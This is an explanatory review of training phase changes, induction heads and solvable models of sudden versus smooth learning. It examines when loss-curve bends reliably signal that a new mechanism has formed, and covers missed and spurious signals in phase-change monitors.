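# Missed and spurious signals when training phase changes are used to detect new learning mechanisms

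## Phase changes in training and the induction-head case

In machine learning, a phase change is a short stretch of training in which some measured quantity changes much faster than before or after. The term comes from physics, by analogy with melting ice, but the quantity may still change smoothly when measured on a fine enough scale. Phase changes interest people who build and oversee AI systems because a few have coincided with a network gaining a new ability. If the two reliably coincided, a developer could watch a curve during training and treat a bend in it as a sign that a new mechanism had formed. Any procedure that does this is a phase-change monitor.

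The best-known case involves language models' ability to learn from their prompts. At about the same time early in training, a small circuit forms inside the network, the model becomes much better at using earlier text, and the training curve shows a slight bump.

### Loss curves, checkpoints and attention heads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probabilities depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs large amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to raise the probability of the token that came next. The error at each position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives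 4.6. The loss is the average error over many positions, and the loss curve plots it against the amount of text processed. The curve normally drops steeply at first and then flattens.

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Researchers can test these months later to work out when an ability appeared, though only to within the gap between one checkpoint and the next.

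Most modern language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a vector (a list of numbers) that successive layers add to. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's vector. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it moves.

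In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat such components as nodes in a graph whose edges are flows of information. A circuit is a part of this graph whose components jointly produce some behaviour. A circuit is also the usual way to describe a mechanism, which is an identifiable computation inside the network that produces an ability.

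In-context learning is a trained model's ability to improve at a new task from examples in its prompt, without any further change to its weights. For example, a model shown a few English words with their French translations will translate the next English word in the list. Because the model acquires this ability during training, in-context learning is the form that learning-to-learn takes in sequence models. A common measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt contains a few worked examples.

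### How an induction head completes a pattern

In the sequence A B C A B ?, each letter stands for an arbitrary token, and the model has to predict what follows the second B. The sensible guess is C, because C followed B last time. An attention head at the second B that simply matched its own token against earlier ones would attend to the first B, and copying from there would give B again. The head has to attend one position later, to C, but nothing in the token C itself marks it as the right place.

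Transformers solve this with two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends mostly to the position just before the current one and copies that token's identity forward, so the vector at C also contains the information that the preceding token was B. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second B matches keys that encode "preceded by B". The head therefore attends to C, and the value it retrieves from there raises the model's score for C as the next token.

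The rule works for any tokens A, B and C. It even completes repeated strings of random tokens, which researchers use to test for induction heads because knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help there. A head computes its attention weights from the contents of the two positions it compares, so an earlier layer must first copy information about each token's predecessor into that token's position. A standard transformer with a single layer therefore cannot form the circuit.

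### The 2022 study

The idea that this circuit has a visible effect on training comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. Most were small models with one to six layers, some with only attention heads and some with MLPs as well, and the group trained versions of these on two different collections of text. Six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were part of an experiment with an altered architecture.

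They wanted a measure of in-context learning that did not depend on a choice of tasks. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that makes good use of earlier text should predict the 500th token better. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later renamed the score token-loss difference and reversed its sign, so that a higher value means better use of context.

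The token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats until the models had processed about 2.5 billion tokens. By about 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there to the end of training, although a flat score does not rule out changes in the underlying mechanisms. At 0.4 nats, the correct token at position 500 gets about 1.5 times the probability of the correct token at position 50 (as a geometric average), compared with about 1.16 times at 0.15 nats. The final level was much the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. For the large models, the whole rise took place in the first one or two per cent of training.

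Other measurements changed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues scored every attention head for prefix matching, the share of its attention that goes to the token an induction head should pick out in a repeated random string. Heads with high scores appeared abruptly. The loss curve showed a bump, where the loss improved visibly faster than before or after, and this was the only place where the curve departed from its steady flattening. The group found this striking because the loss averages over so many tokens that a visible change had to be widespread. Many abilities that people care about, such as arithmetic, would have a microscopic effect on that average, so anyone using the loss to detect new learning could miss them.

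The group also checked how the model's predictions changed during the window on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The last token of the recurring name "Dursleys" became much easier for the model to predict. The first appearance of "Mrs Potter" became harder, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again. A copying rule would produce both the gain and the error.

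One-layer models showed no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. That fits the induction account, but models with one layer differ from deeper ones in many ways. The group therefore changed the architecture so that the circuit would be easy to form at any depth. In these "smeared key" models, the key at position *j* becomes a blend of two neighbouring keys:

k_j ← σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_{j−1}

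Here α is a number learned for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the function of the previous-token head, since the key at C now contains some of the key at B. With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never develop, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than matched controls. The whole transition moved earlier, whereas if induction heads were only one of several large contributors, part of the improvement should have stayed at the old time.

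The most direct evidence came from ablation, or switching off a component and measuring how much worse the model performs. The group ran each small model once and recorded all its attention weights. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the recorded weights held fixed, so that removing the head could not change where later heads attended. They performed more than 50,000 of these ablations across heads and checkpoints. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference depended on induction heads from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The results for small models with MLPs also pointed to induction heads, but the group called them only suggestive because interactions between MLPs and attention heads can make a single ablation hard to interpret.

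Two outside researchers commented on the work by invitation. Adam Scherlis reported that a team at Redwood Research, a safety research group, had reliably found the circuit in two-layer attention-only models. When the team replaced the previous-token head's attention with a rule that always looks exactly one token back, they recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and a version that also matched two preceding tokens added another 10%. The standard description of an induction head therefore leaves part of the head's effect unexplained, even in a tiny model. Tom Lieberum found heads that met the definition in publicly available models with billions of parameters.

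### What the authors themselves doubted

Olsson and colleagues described their case for large models as circumstantial, in part because they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each full-scale model, most of them taken after twice as many steps as the one before. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so about one snapshot falls inside it. With snapshots that far apart, two separate events could look simultaneous. The small models, with 200 evenly spaced snapshots each, do not have this problem. But every model in the study was trained only once, and all models on a given dataset processed the same text in the same order.

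A second worry was that induction heads and in-context learning might share a cause. The network may be learning to combine heads across layers, which makes induction and other mechanisms possible. In-context learning might then come partly from those other mechanisms, which are less visible than induction heads. This explanation cannot hold for the one-layer smeared-key model, which has no second layer of heads. But the study does not rule it out for a 40-layer model, and the authors thought it the most compelling alternative.

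Ablations could have helped settle the question, but the group had not run any on the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to ablate, and testing each ablation takes more compute, so the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than model size.

The study is best read as the origin of an idea, because later work disputes how much of in-context learning induction heads explain, especially in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with a loss that excluded every position a model could predict by copying what had followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. Copying ability fell sharply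 and the phase change disappeared. The model still learned tasks whose answers appear nowhere in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples. It began to do so at about the same point in training as an ordinary model, so a monitor designed to detect the phase change reported in 2022 would have missed this learning.

### Three claims behind one bend

Someone who sees a bend in a training curve may claim that something changed, that a mechanism formed, or that a specific mechanism formed, such as the induction circuit. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

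A training curve is enough to show that something changed. To show that a mechanism formed, researchers have to look inside the network, by scoring its components at successive checkpoints or by removing them. Identifying the mechanism takes further evidence, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. For example, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, completes repeated patterns with a different circuit from the one described above. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head uses that position to attend to the token after it. Testing the model's behaviour on repeated strings would not distinguish the two circuits.

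The 2022 study supports all three claims for small attention-only models, and its ablations link the induction heads to the measured ability. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it shows that something changed and that heads with induction behaviour appeared. The claim that those heads account for most of the larger model's in-context learning is extrapolated from smaller models.

A mechanism's presence also doesn't show that the model relies on it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copied strings of random tokens into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This reliably raised induction-head activity, but scores on standard few-shot benchmarks barely changed. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on a separate set of simple function tasks. A detector based on induction-head activity would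 have correctly identified the mechanism but misled its users about the models' few-shot ability.

### How a monitor can be right or wrong

At any point in training, a monitor may or may not report a phase change, and a new mechanism may or may not have formed, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | A new mechanism formed | No new mechanism formed |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports a phase change** | Correct alarm | Spurious signal (false positive) |
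| **Monitor reports nothing** | Missed signal (false negative) | Correct silence |

The table is based on the middle claim, that a mechanism formed. An alarm that coincides with a new mechanism therefore counts as correct even if the developer misidentifies it, which is a separate mistake. Filling in the table for a real training run also requires a way to find out what formed without relying on the monitor. Otherwise, when the curve is uneventful, a developer cannot tell whether the monitor missed a new mechanism or none formed.

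The 2022 study contains a small example of how a spurious signal could arise. About 5 billion tokens into training the small models, the schedule reduced weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. Every loss curve deviated slightly at that step, and one measurement of the attention heads showed a clear kink. Olsson and colleagues could dismiss the kink as unrelated to the phase change because they knew the schedule, but a monitor that had only the curves might have raised an alarm.

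The same study contains a candidate for a missed signal. In the six-layer attention-only model, an unusual head that was not an induction head developed during the later half of training. Removing it had an effect similar to undoing the phase change. The study lists the head among its unexplained observations and reports no second bump alongside it. Nobody established what the head did, so it remains only a candidate.

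A more sensitive monitor would catch more events like that late head, but it would also flag more kinks like the one from the schedule. Adjusting the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, without addressing the causes of either. Three of these causes matter most.

Researchers can miss a mechanism that forms gradually, because no short stretch of training stands out. They can also miss many mechanisms that each form abruptly but at different times, because the separate drops in loss average into a smooth curve. Barez and colleagues conclude that most transitions are too small to find in the overall loss, and that the lack of a bump is no evidence that nothing happened. Spurious signals come from the scoring method or the training run. Scores on a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can jump suddenly while the underlying probabilities improve steadily,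 and a change in the training schedule can bend a curve without any new mechanism forming.

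## What theory predicts about sudden, gradual and overlapping learning

Neither head of an induction circuit is much use without the other, so training changes each one very little while the other is missing. Theorists have built models of this idea that are simple enough to solve exactly. These models show why some mechanisms appear suddenly after a long wait, and how a network could acquire thousands of mechanisms this way while its loss curve stays smooth.

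### Why a mechanism with two parts arrives late

Suppose a mechanism has two parts with strengths *a* and *b*, and its output is their product. It works perfectly when ab = 1 and does nothing when either strength is zero. A suitable loss is

L = (1 − ab)² / 2

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes each number in the direction that lowers the loss, and changes it faster where the loss is steeper. With very small steps, the two strengths follow the equations

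da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

where *t* is training time. The growth rate of *a* is proportional to *b*, and the growth rate of *b* is proportional to *a*. If both start near zero, both barely move.

Let the two parts start equal and positive, so that they stay equal, and write *w* for the product ab. Then

dw/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − w) = 2w(1 − w)

The solution is an S-curve that starts from the initial value w₀:

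w(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/w₀ − 1)e^(−2t))

Setting *w* to one half gives a half-way time of ½ ln(1/w₀ − 1). This is about 2.3 when w₀ is 0.01 and 6.9 when w₀ is 0.000001, so a starting value ten thousand times smaller triples the half-way time. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ln 9, or about 2.2, whatever the value of w₀.

A mechanism with a single part learns without a plateau. With strength θ and loss (1 − θ)²/2, the equation is dθ/dt = 1 − θ, and starting from zero the solution is θ = 1 − e^(−t), which is steepest at the beginning. The rise from 10% to 90% takes exactly ln 9, the same as for the two-part mechanism. The two-part mechanism looks sudden because a long flat stretch comes before its rise.

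Adding more parts makes the wait longer relative to the rise. If the output is a product of three equal strengths, each starting at 0.01, the wait is about 50 times as long as the rise.

| Mechanism | Starting output | Half-way time | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | 0 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Two parts | 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Two parts | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Three parts | 0.000001 | 99 | 2.0 |

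During the plateau, *w* grows steadily. While it is small, it multiplies by about 7.4 in every unit of time, so it goes from one millionth to one thousandth in about 3.5 units. Meanwhile, the loss falls only from 0.500 to 0.499. This growth would be almost invisible in a plot of the loss, but would appear as a straight line in a plot of the logarithm of *w*.

Something similar happens in real networks that learn parity, the task of deciding whether a fixed, unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Barak and colleagues showed in 2022 that standard networks learn this task in a sharp transition. According to the summary of their result in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a quantity called the Fourier gap grows gradually before the transition without affecting the loss curve. Researchers who want earlier warnings therefore look for measures of a network's internals that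 behave like log *w*.

The plateau depends on the initial sizes of the parts. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a² − b² stays constant throughout training in the two-part model. If one part starts out much larger than the other, it hardly changes, and the smaller part learns without delay, as in the one-part model. The S-curve therefore requires all the parts to start out weak. This fits the smeared-key experiment, where building in the previous-token step let two-layer models learn to use context sooner. An induction head must still learn its own queries, keys and values, so the two-part model gives no reason to expect the delay to disappear.

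Nam and colleagues propose a research programme in which theorists study such layered products before turning to the nonlinear functions inside real networks. They argue that the mutual amplification of layers already accounts for several puzzling behaviours of deep networks. In the two-part model, the exact S-curve holds only with a squared-error loss, infinitely small training steps and a mechanism that does not interact with any other.

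### From one plateau to a staircase

At a = b = 0 both growth rates are zero, but the loss is far from its minimum. This point is a saddle, where the loss is level but falls in some directions further out. A network that starts near a saddle stays near it for a while before moving away.

Larger networks have many saddles, and training can pass close to several in turn. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), this produces saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which the loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops while the network computes increasingly complex functions. Researchers have proved that these dynamics occur in certain linear networks and in two-layer nonlinear networks trained on particular data. When the paper appeared, nobody had proved this for the whole of training in deeper networks.

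For attention, *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a simplified model with very small initial weights. In the first stage, some weights quickly settle into a simple structure, while the query and key weights stay close to their tiny starting values because the loss has no slope at the starting point that would move them. The length of this stage grows with the logarithm of one over the initial weight size, as the wait does in the two-part model. A bend this early would reflect learning outside the query and key weights, so a developer would be wrong to read it as the formation of a selective attention pattern.

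### One drop or several in linear attention

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete theory of this kind for in-context learning. Each prompt contains *N* worked examples, which pair an input vector *x* with a number *y*, followed by a new input, x_q, whose *y* the model has to predict. Every *y* is a weighted sum of the entries of its *x*. The weights are the same throughout a prompt but change from one prompt to the next, so memorising them doesn't help.

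The model has a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax, the step that turns match scores into attention weights. Its output is still a nonlinear function of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of writing down the same kind of attention head. Let β be the average of *y* times *x* over the examples in the prompt. If a single matrix U combines the query and key weights, head *i* contributes

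v_i · βᵀ U_i x_q

to the prediction. If keys and queries are separate, and each is a single vector, it contributes

v_i · (βᵀk_i)(q_iᵀx_q)

The merged version is a product of two trainable factors, and the separate version is a product of three.

In the merged version, training has only two kinds of resting point, the unstable one at zero and the best solution. The loss stays flat and then falls once. The time taken to leave the plateau is proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial weight size. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, learning follows a rescaled form of the S-curve derived above.

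The separate version learns in steps. The inputs vary more along some directions than others, and the heads learn these directions one at a time, from largest variance to smallest. With *D* directions, there are 2^D kinds of resting point, one for each subset of directions a network might have learned. Training from small initial weights visits D + 1 of them. In a test with four directions whose variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss fell in four separate drops. For very long prompts, the loss on each plateau equals the total variance of the directions still to be learned, so it goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and then 0. The time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so the weakest direction in this example takes about 16 times as long as the strongest.

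While the model learns a direction, the three factors in that direction's head grow together. In the limit of long prompts, with a variance of one, Zhang and colleagues' equation for each factor becomes dv/dt = v² − v⁵, which is the three-part model in the table above.

Both versions end up with nearly the same algorithm, least-squares regression on the examples in the prompt. Two networks with the same final ability can therefore have one bend or four in their loss curves, depending on how a programmer arranged the weights. On each plateau, the separate version already performs a cruder regression that uses only the directions learned so far. A developer who concluded that in-context learning began at the first drop would be right, but in the four-direction example 60% of the loss would remain after that drop.

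The number of plateaus also depends on how many vectors make up each head's keys and queries, and real attention heads have several. With eight directions to learn, one vector per head gives eight plateaus in the loss curve, two vectors give four obvious plateaus, and four vectors give two. Once a head's value weight has grown, the rest of that head learns quickly, so later directions follow after a brief pause or none, and counting plateaus would miss them.

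Larger initial weights shorten all the plateaus. At the largest size Zhang and colleagues tried, the steps disappeared and the loss decayed from the start in both versions. They suggest that practical networks fall between these extremes, and that the bump associated with induction heads may be such a mixture. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight updates, can also remove the steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser that makes updates about equally strong in every direction of a weight matrix. Under that rule, linear attention learns all its heads at once.

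Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax in simulations and found the same main contrast, with the loss dropping once for merged weights and several times for separate ones. Their mathematical analysis covers only a single layer without softmax, with normally distributed inputs, very small initial weights and a loss computed only on the final answer. Their explanation of the repeated drops also assumes a particular pattern in the weights, which closely matches the simulations. A language model learns many other things at the same time, and any of them could obscure the drops.

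### A copy head that appears without warning

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) asked when the previous-token head of an induction circuit, which they call a copy head, appears. They studied networks with one layer and one head. The inputs were sequences of random tokens, and the correct answer at each position was the previous token.

The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and calculates which attention pattern is most probable after *P* training sequences. The task's symmetry reduces the candidates to mixtures of two patterns, one that attends equally to every position and one that attends only to the preceding token.

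With softmax attention, attending roughly equally to everything is the more probable solution below about 300 training sequences, and copying is more probable above that number. The best solution switches abruptly at this point, which physicists call a first-order transition, as when water freezes. The loss drops sharply at the switch, and networks trained on slightly less data show no partly formed copy pattern.

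Linear attention has no such switch. The theory predicts that the head contributes nothing below about 23 sequences, then begins to attend to all tokens equally. The strength of this pattern grows continuously from zero, which makes the change a second-order transition. From roughly 320 sequences, attention shifts gradually towards the preceding token. This is a crossover, meaning that no quantity jumps or has a kink. The loss falls quickly, plateaus and then falls more slowly, even though the copy pattern develops smoothly.

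The group trained networks with the Adam optimiser and found close agreement with the theory for both softmax and linear attention. All the softmax runs reached the best solution. Some linear-attention runs got stuck in worse ones, and the group left those out of the comparison.

Lavie and colleagues study a transition to copying in softmax attention that occurs as the amount of training data increases. Each point on their curve is a separate network trained to completion, whereas a developer usually watches one network over many training steps. They conclude that nothing observable signals the onset of copying, and that this suggests fundamental limits on monitoring. That conclusion goes further than the evidence when applied to a single training run. In the two-part model, *w* grows exponentially during the plateau, and measuring the right internal quantity would reveal this growth. Finished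 networks could therefore jump from one solution to the other as the data increases, while every individual run contains measurable progress towards the new solution.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern of drops with and without softmax, whereas in the copy task softmax determines the type of transition. These results are compatible because the first concerns what happens as training proceeds on a regression task, and the second concerns what happens as the amount of data changes in a copying task.

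The copy-head theory also leaves out much of a language model. It assumes extremely wide networks, random and independent tokens, and a training signal that rewards copying directly. In a language model, the benefit of copying comes through a later head. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer model as the natural next step and leave open whether the second layer would change the type of transition.

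### How many small jumps add up to a smooth curve

So far each model has had one ability to learn. A language model has to learn many, and they differ enormously in how often they are useful. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this variation explains how sudden learning and smooth loss curves can coexist. It assumes that models learn in discrete units, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum could be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. In this model, networks learn the most useful quanta first.

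Suppose the skill ranked *k* is needed on a fraction p_k of tokens, with

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. This is a power law like the one that describes word frequencies, where a few items are very common and a long tail is rare. If each skill saves the same amount of loss whenever it is needed, the loss still to be removed after the network has learned the first *n* skills is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others. Adding up the tail gives

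remaining loss ∝ n^−α

To bring in training time, assume that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The skill ranked *n* then takes a time proportional to n^(α+1), so after *S* steps the network has learned about S^(1/(α+1)) skills. Substituting this into the previous line gives

remaining loss ∝ S^(−α/(α+1))

With α = 0.4, the exponent is about 0.29. Ten times as much training gives the network about five times as many skills and roughly halves the remaining loss. The total loss follows a smooth power law even though the network learns each skill in a single step.

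Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to test the idea. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label that selected one of 500 tasks. Each task was to compute the parity of its own set of three bits, and the task frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss across tasks declined smoothly.

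The researchers in this experiment knew the tasks in advance, so they could plot each one separately. A developer who had only the average across tasks would have seen a smooth curve with no sign of the hundreds of abrupt changes.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, added the training dynamics that the quantization model leaves out. They gave each skill its own two-part product, so each follows the S-curve derived above, stretched in time in proportion to the skill's rarity. From this they proved the exponent α/(α+1), assuming practically unlimited data and a model with room for many more skills than it learns in the available time. After they fitted one constant to how a two-layer network learned a single skill, their model predicted when the network would learn four more. It also predicted the timing of skills in a small transformer.

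Their formula also predicts how soon the steps begin to overlap. If α = 0.4 and every skill starts at one millionth of its final strength, training time grows by about 38% between the moment a skill reaches 10% of its final strength and the moment it reaches 90%. The second skill arrives 2.6 times as late as the first, so those two rises are clearly separate. The ratio between successive arrival times soon shrinks, though. The fifth skill begins its rise before the fourth has finished, and when the hundredth skill is halfway, more than 20 skills are between 10% and 90%.

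Under these assumptions, only the first few and most frequent skills leave separate bends. A bump early in training, like the one associated with induction heads, could be followed by many later transitions that leave no separate bend.

This model is limited because its skills are built in, and training only has to increase their strengths. A real network has to discover each skill, and its neurons could start learning several at once and interfere with one another. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* that learning can still happen in separate steps despite this complication. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random sample of data for each update to the weights.

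In their setting, a two-layer network learns to imitate a target made up of many hidden neurons, each of which responds to its own direction in the input. The target neuron ranked *p* has strength proportional to p^−β, with β greater than one half. The theorem gives each target neuron a learning time. Until just before that time, the student network has made almost no progress on it, and just afterwards the student has learned it almost completely. These times are proportional to p^β, apart from logarithmic factors. The total loss then falls as

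remaining loss ∝ t^(−(2β−1)/β)

until the network runs out of neurons. For β = 1, the remaining loss is inversely proportional to training time. The exponent differs from the one in the quantization model because learning time here depends on a neuron's strength, while its contribution to the loss depends on the strength squared.

The proof works because once the network learns a target neuron, it removes that neuron from the remaining error and leaves the others almost undisturbed. The proof requires very high-dimensional inputs, perpendicular target directions, fresh data at every step and tasks that are each hard enough to cause a long plateau. Under these conditions, ordinary gradient descent can learn individual parts abruptly while the total error falls smoothly. Whether language contains such parts is an empirical question.

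### How small a step would a monitor have to detect?

Consider a skill that a language model needs on one token in 10,000, and suppose that learning it saves 2 nats each time. On those tokens the change is dramatic, since the probability of the correct token rises by a factor of about 7.4. The average loss falls by

2 × 1/10,000 = 0.0002 nats

By comparison, a copying rule that saved 1 nat on one token in 20 would lower the average by 0.05 nats, 250 times as much.

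How that compares with the noise in a loss curve depends on how much the loss varies from token to token. Michaud and colleagues measured it on about 10 million tokens of test text with the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses between about 3.5 and 7 nats. A standard deviation of 3 nats is a reasonable assumption for a distribution of that shape. The sampling error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tokens, treating the tokens as independent:

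| Tokens averaged | Sampling error (nats) | Error compared with a 0.0002-nat step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.003 | 15 times as large |
| 10 million | 0.00095 | about 5 times as large |
| 900 million | 0.0001 | half as large |

If each point on a training curve is the average loss on a fresh batch of a million tokens, noise hides the step. Averaging 900 such batches would reduce the sampling error to half the size of the step, but the rest of the model would keep improving in the meantime.

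A developer can greatly reduce sampling noise by testing successive checkpoints on the same text, so it isn't a fundamental obstacle. Tokens that are hard for one checkpoint are usually hard for the next, so most of the variation cancels. If the new skill were the only difference between two checkpoints, it would change the loss on about 1,000 of 10 million tokens. The sampling error of the difference would be around 0.000006 nats, and the step in average loss would be more than 30 times as large.

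The harder problem is that the loss is also falling for other reasons. Suppose it is 1 nat above the level it will eventually reach, and falls as a power of training time with exponent 0.077. The quantization model gives this exponent for α = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues estimated by comparing Pythia models of different sizes. In the earlier example, a two-part skill rises while training time grows by 38%. Over that period, the loss falls by about 0.024 nats, roughly 120 times the contribution of the new skill. To identify the skill from the average loss, a developer would need to predict how much the loss would have fallen without it, with an error of less than 1%.

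If the developer knew which tokens needed the skill, the drop would be easy to detect, because averaged over just those 1,000 tokens it is 2 nats, with a sampling error of about 0.1. Researchers who split the loss into groups of tokens use this advantage, but they first have to find useful groups.

### Are there phase changes everywhere?

The idea that most learning consists of hidden phase changes is older than the quantization model. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum called phase changes a general phenomenon of training. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to give correct answers on new ones. They had analysed a small transformer that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) and seen phase changes in several other toy tasks. Their example from large models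 was the induction head. Michaud and colleagues credit a later paper by Nanda and others with the conjecture that phase changes may be ubiquitous, and say it strongly influenced their own work.

The solvable models make the conjecture plausible, because useful circuits often need several parts at once, but they don't imply it. In the same models, the plateau shrinks or disappears when the initial weights are large or when one part is already in place. In linear attention, the copy pattern forms smoothly as the amount of data grows. A language model late in training already contains many parts that a new mechanism could reuse, so according to the two-part account, later mechanisms would form more gradually.

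Michaud and colleagues looked for direct evidence in language models by tracking the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. The loss dropped at one particular size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. If the quantization model is right, those tokens depend on several skills that arrive separately. But the improvement could also be gradual rather than a series of separate steps. The researchers acknowledge that even the sharp drops might be noise, since they did not compare runs with different random seeds. Because they compared finished models, their results would not establish how learning proceeds within one training run.

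They also tried to count the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. Many groups had a clear theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank, with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but does little to test it. The method also assumes that each token depends on a single skill, which they say is likely unrealistic.

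Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. In the interview *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud presents the averaging of small jumps as a possibility, and the parity experiment and the later proofs support that.

A developer can't tell from a smooth power-law loss curve whether a model learned in thousands of small jumps or in none, because theories of both kinds predict the same curve. In one family of theories without jumps, the network gradually improves its approximation to a smooth function, and the loss falls as a power of the amount of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* proposes a common framework for this account and the one based on discrete skills.

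## Controlled experiments on small models trained to learn from examples

In theory, a mechanism with several parts can form suddenly. To test whether this explains sudden learning in a real transformer, researchers need a task for which they know exactly what the network has to learn, such as a synthetic few-shot task. Each training sequence contains a few labelled examples and then a query, and the network has to predict the query's label. Researchers generate the data, so they decide whether the network can get the answer from the examples, from memory or from either. They can also write test sequences that only one of these strategies solves. Because the networks are small, researchers can train one many times, changing a single component each time.

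### A sudden drop in a two-way choice

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) built such a task from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two different characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The group reassigned labels at random from a set of five in every sequence, so memorising which label belonged to which character didn't help. The main experiments used 50 characters and a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs.

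Accuracy first settled at 50%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five labels, so the network had learned to divide its probability between the two labels in the sequence but not which one was correct. The loss at this plateau was ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The loss then dropped suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network did nearly as well on characters and pairs of labels not used in training, so it had learned a general rule.

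Induction heads appeared at the same time as the drop. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour, and one became much stronger than the rest. Removing that head reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. But the network reached 98% accuracy with only the strongest head left in that layer, and about 98% with only the other seven. The heads' contributions add up, and the network has more of these heads than it needs. Anyone who removes heads one at a time to test whether a mechanism has formed could wrongly dismiss most of them.

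The spare heads did affect timing. The network still learned the task when the group trained it with any single second-layer head, but the drop came later than in the full network and at a different time for each head.

### Three smooth curves under a sharp one

To find the cause of the drop, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed some of the network's internal values from the start of training, so that one part of the circuit already worked perfectly, and let the network learn the rest. If the drop occurs because several parts depend on one another, supplying all but one of them should produce a smooth curve with no plateau, like the one-part mechanism's curve in the previous section. They applied clamping to a network with only the strongest induction head in its second layer.

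| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 steps |
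| First layer and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The group identified three subcircuits from these curves. One, in the first layer, carries each token's identity forward to the next position, one matches the query against that information, and one copies the chosen label to the output. Earlier accounts focused on matching and mostly treated copying as easy. The evidence is clearest for copying, whose curve was smooth when the network had nothing else to learn. The group inferred the first-layer subcircuit from how much the drop changed when they supplied it.

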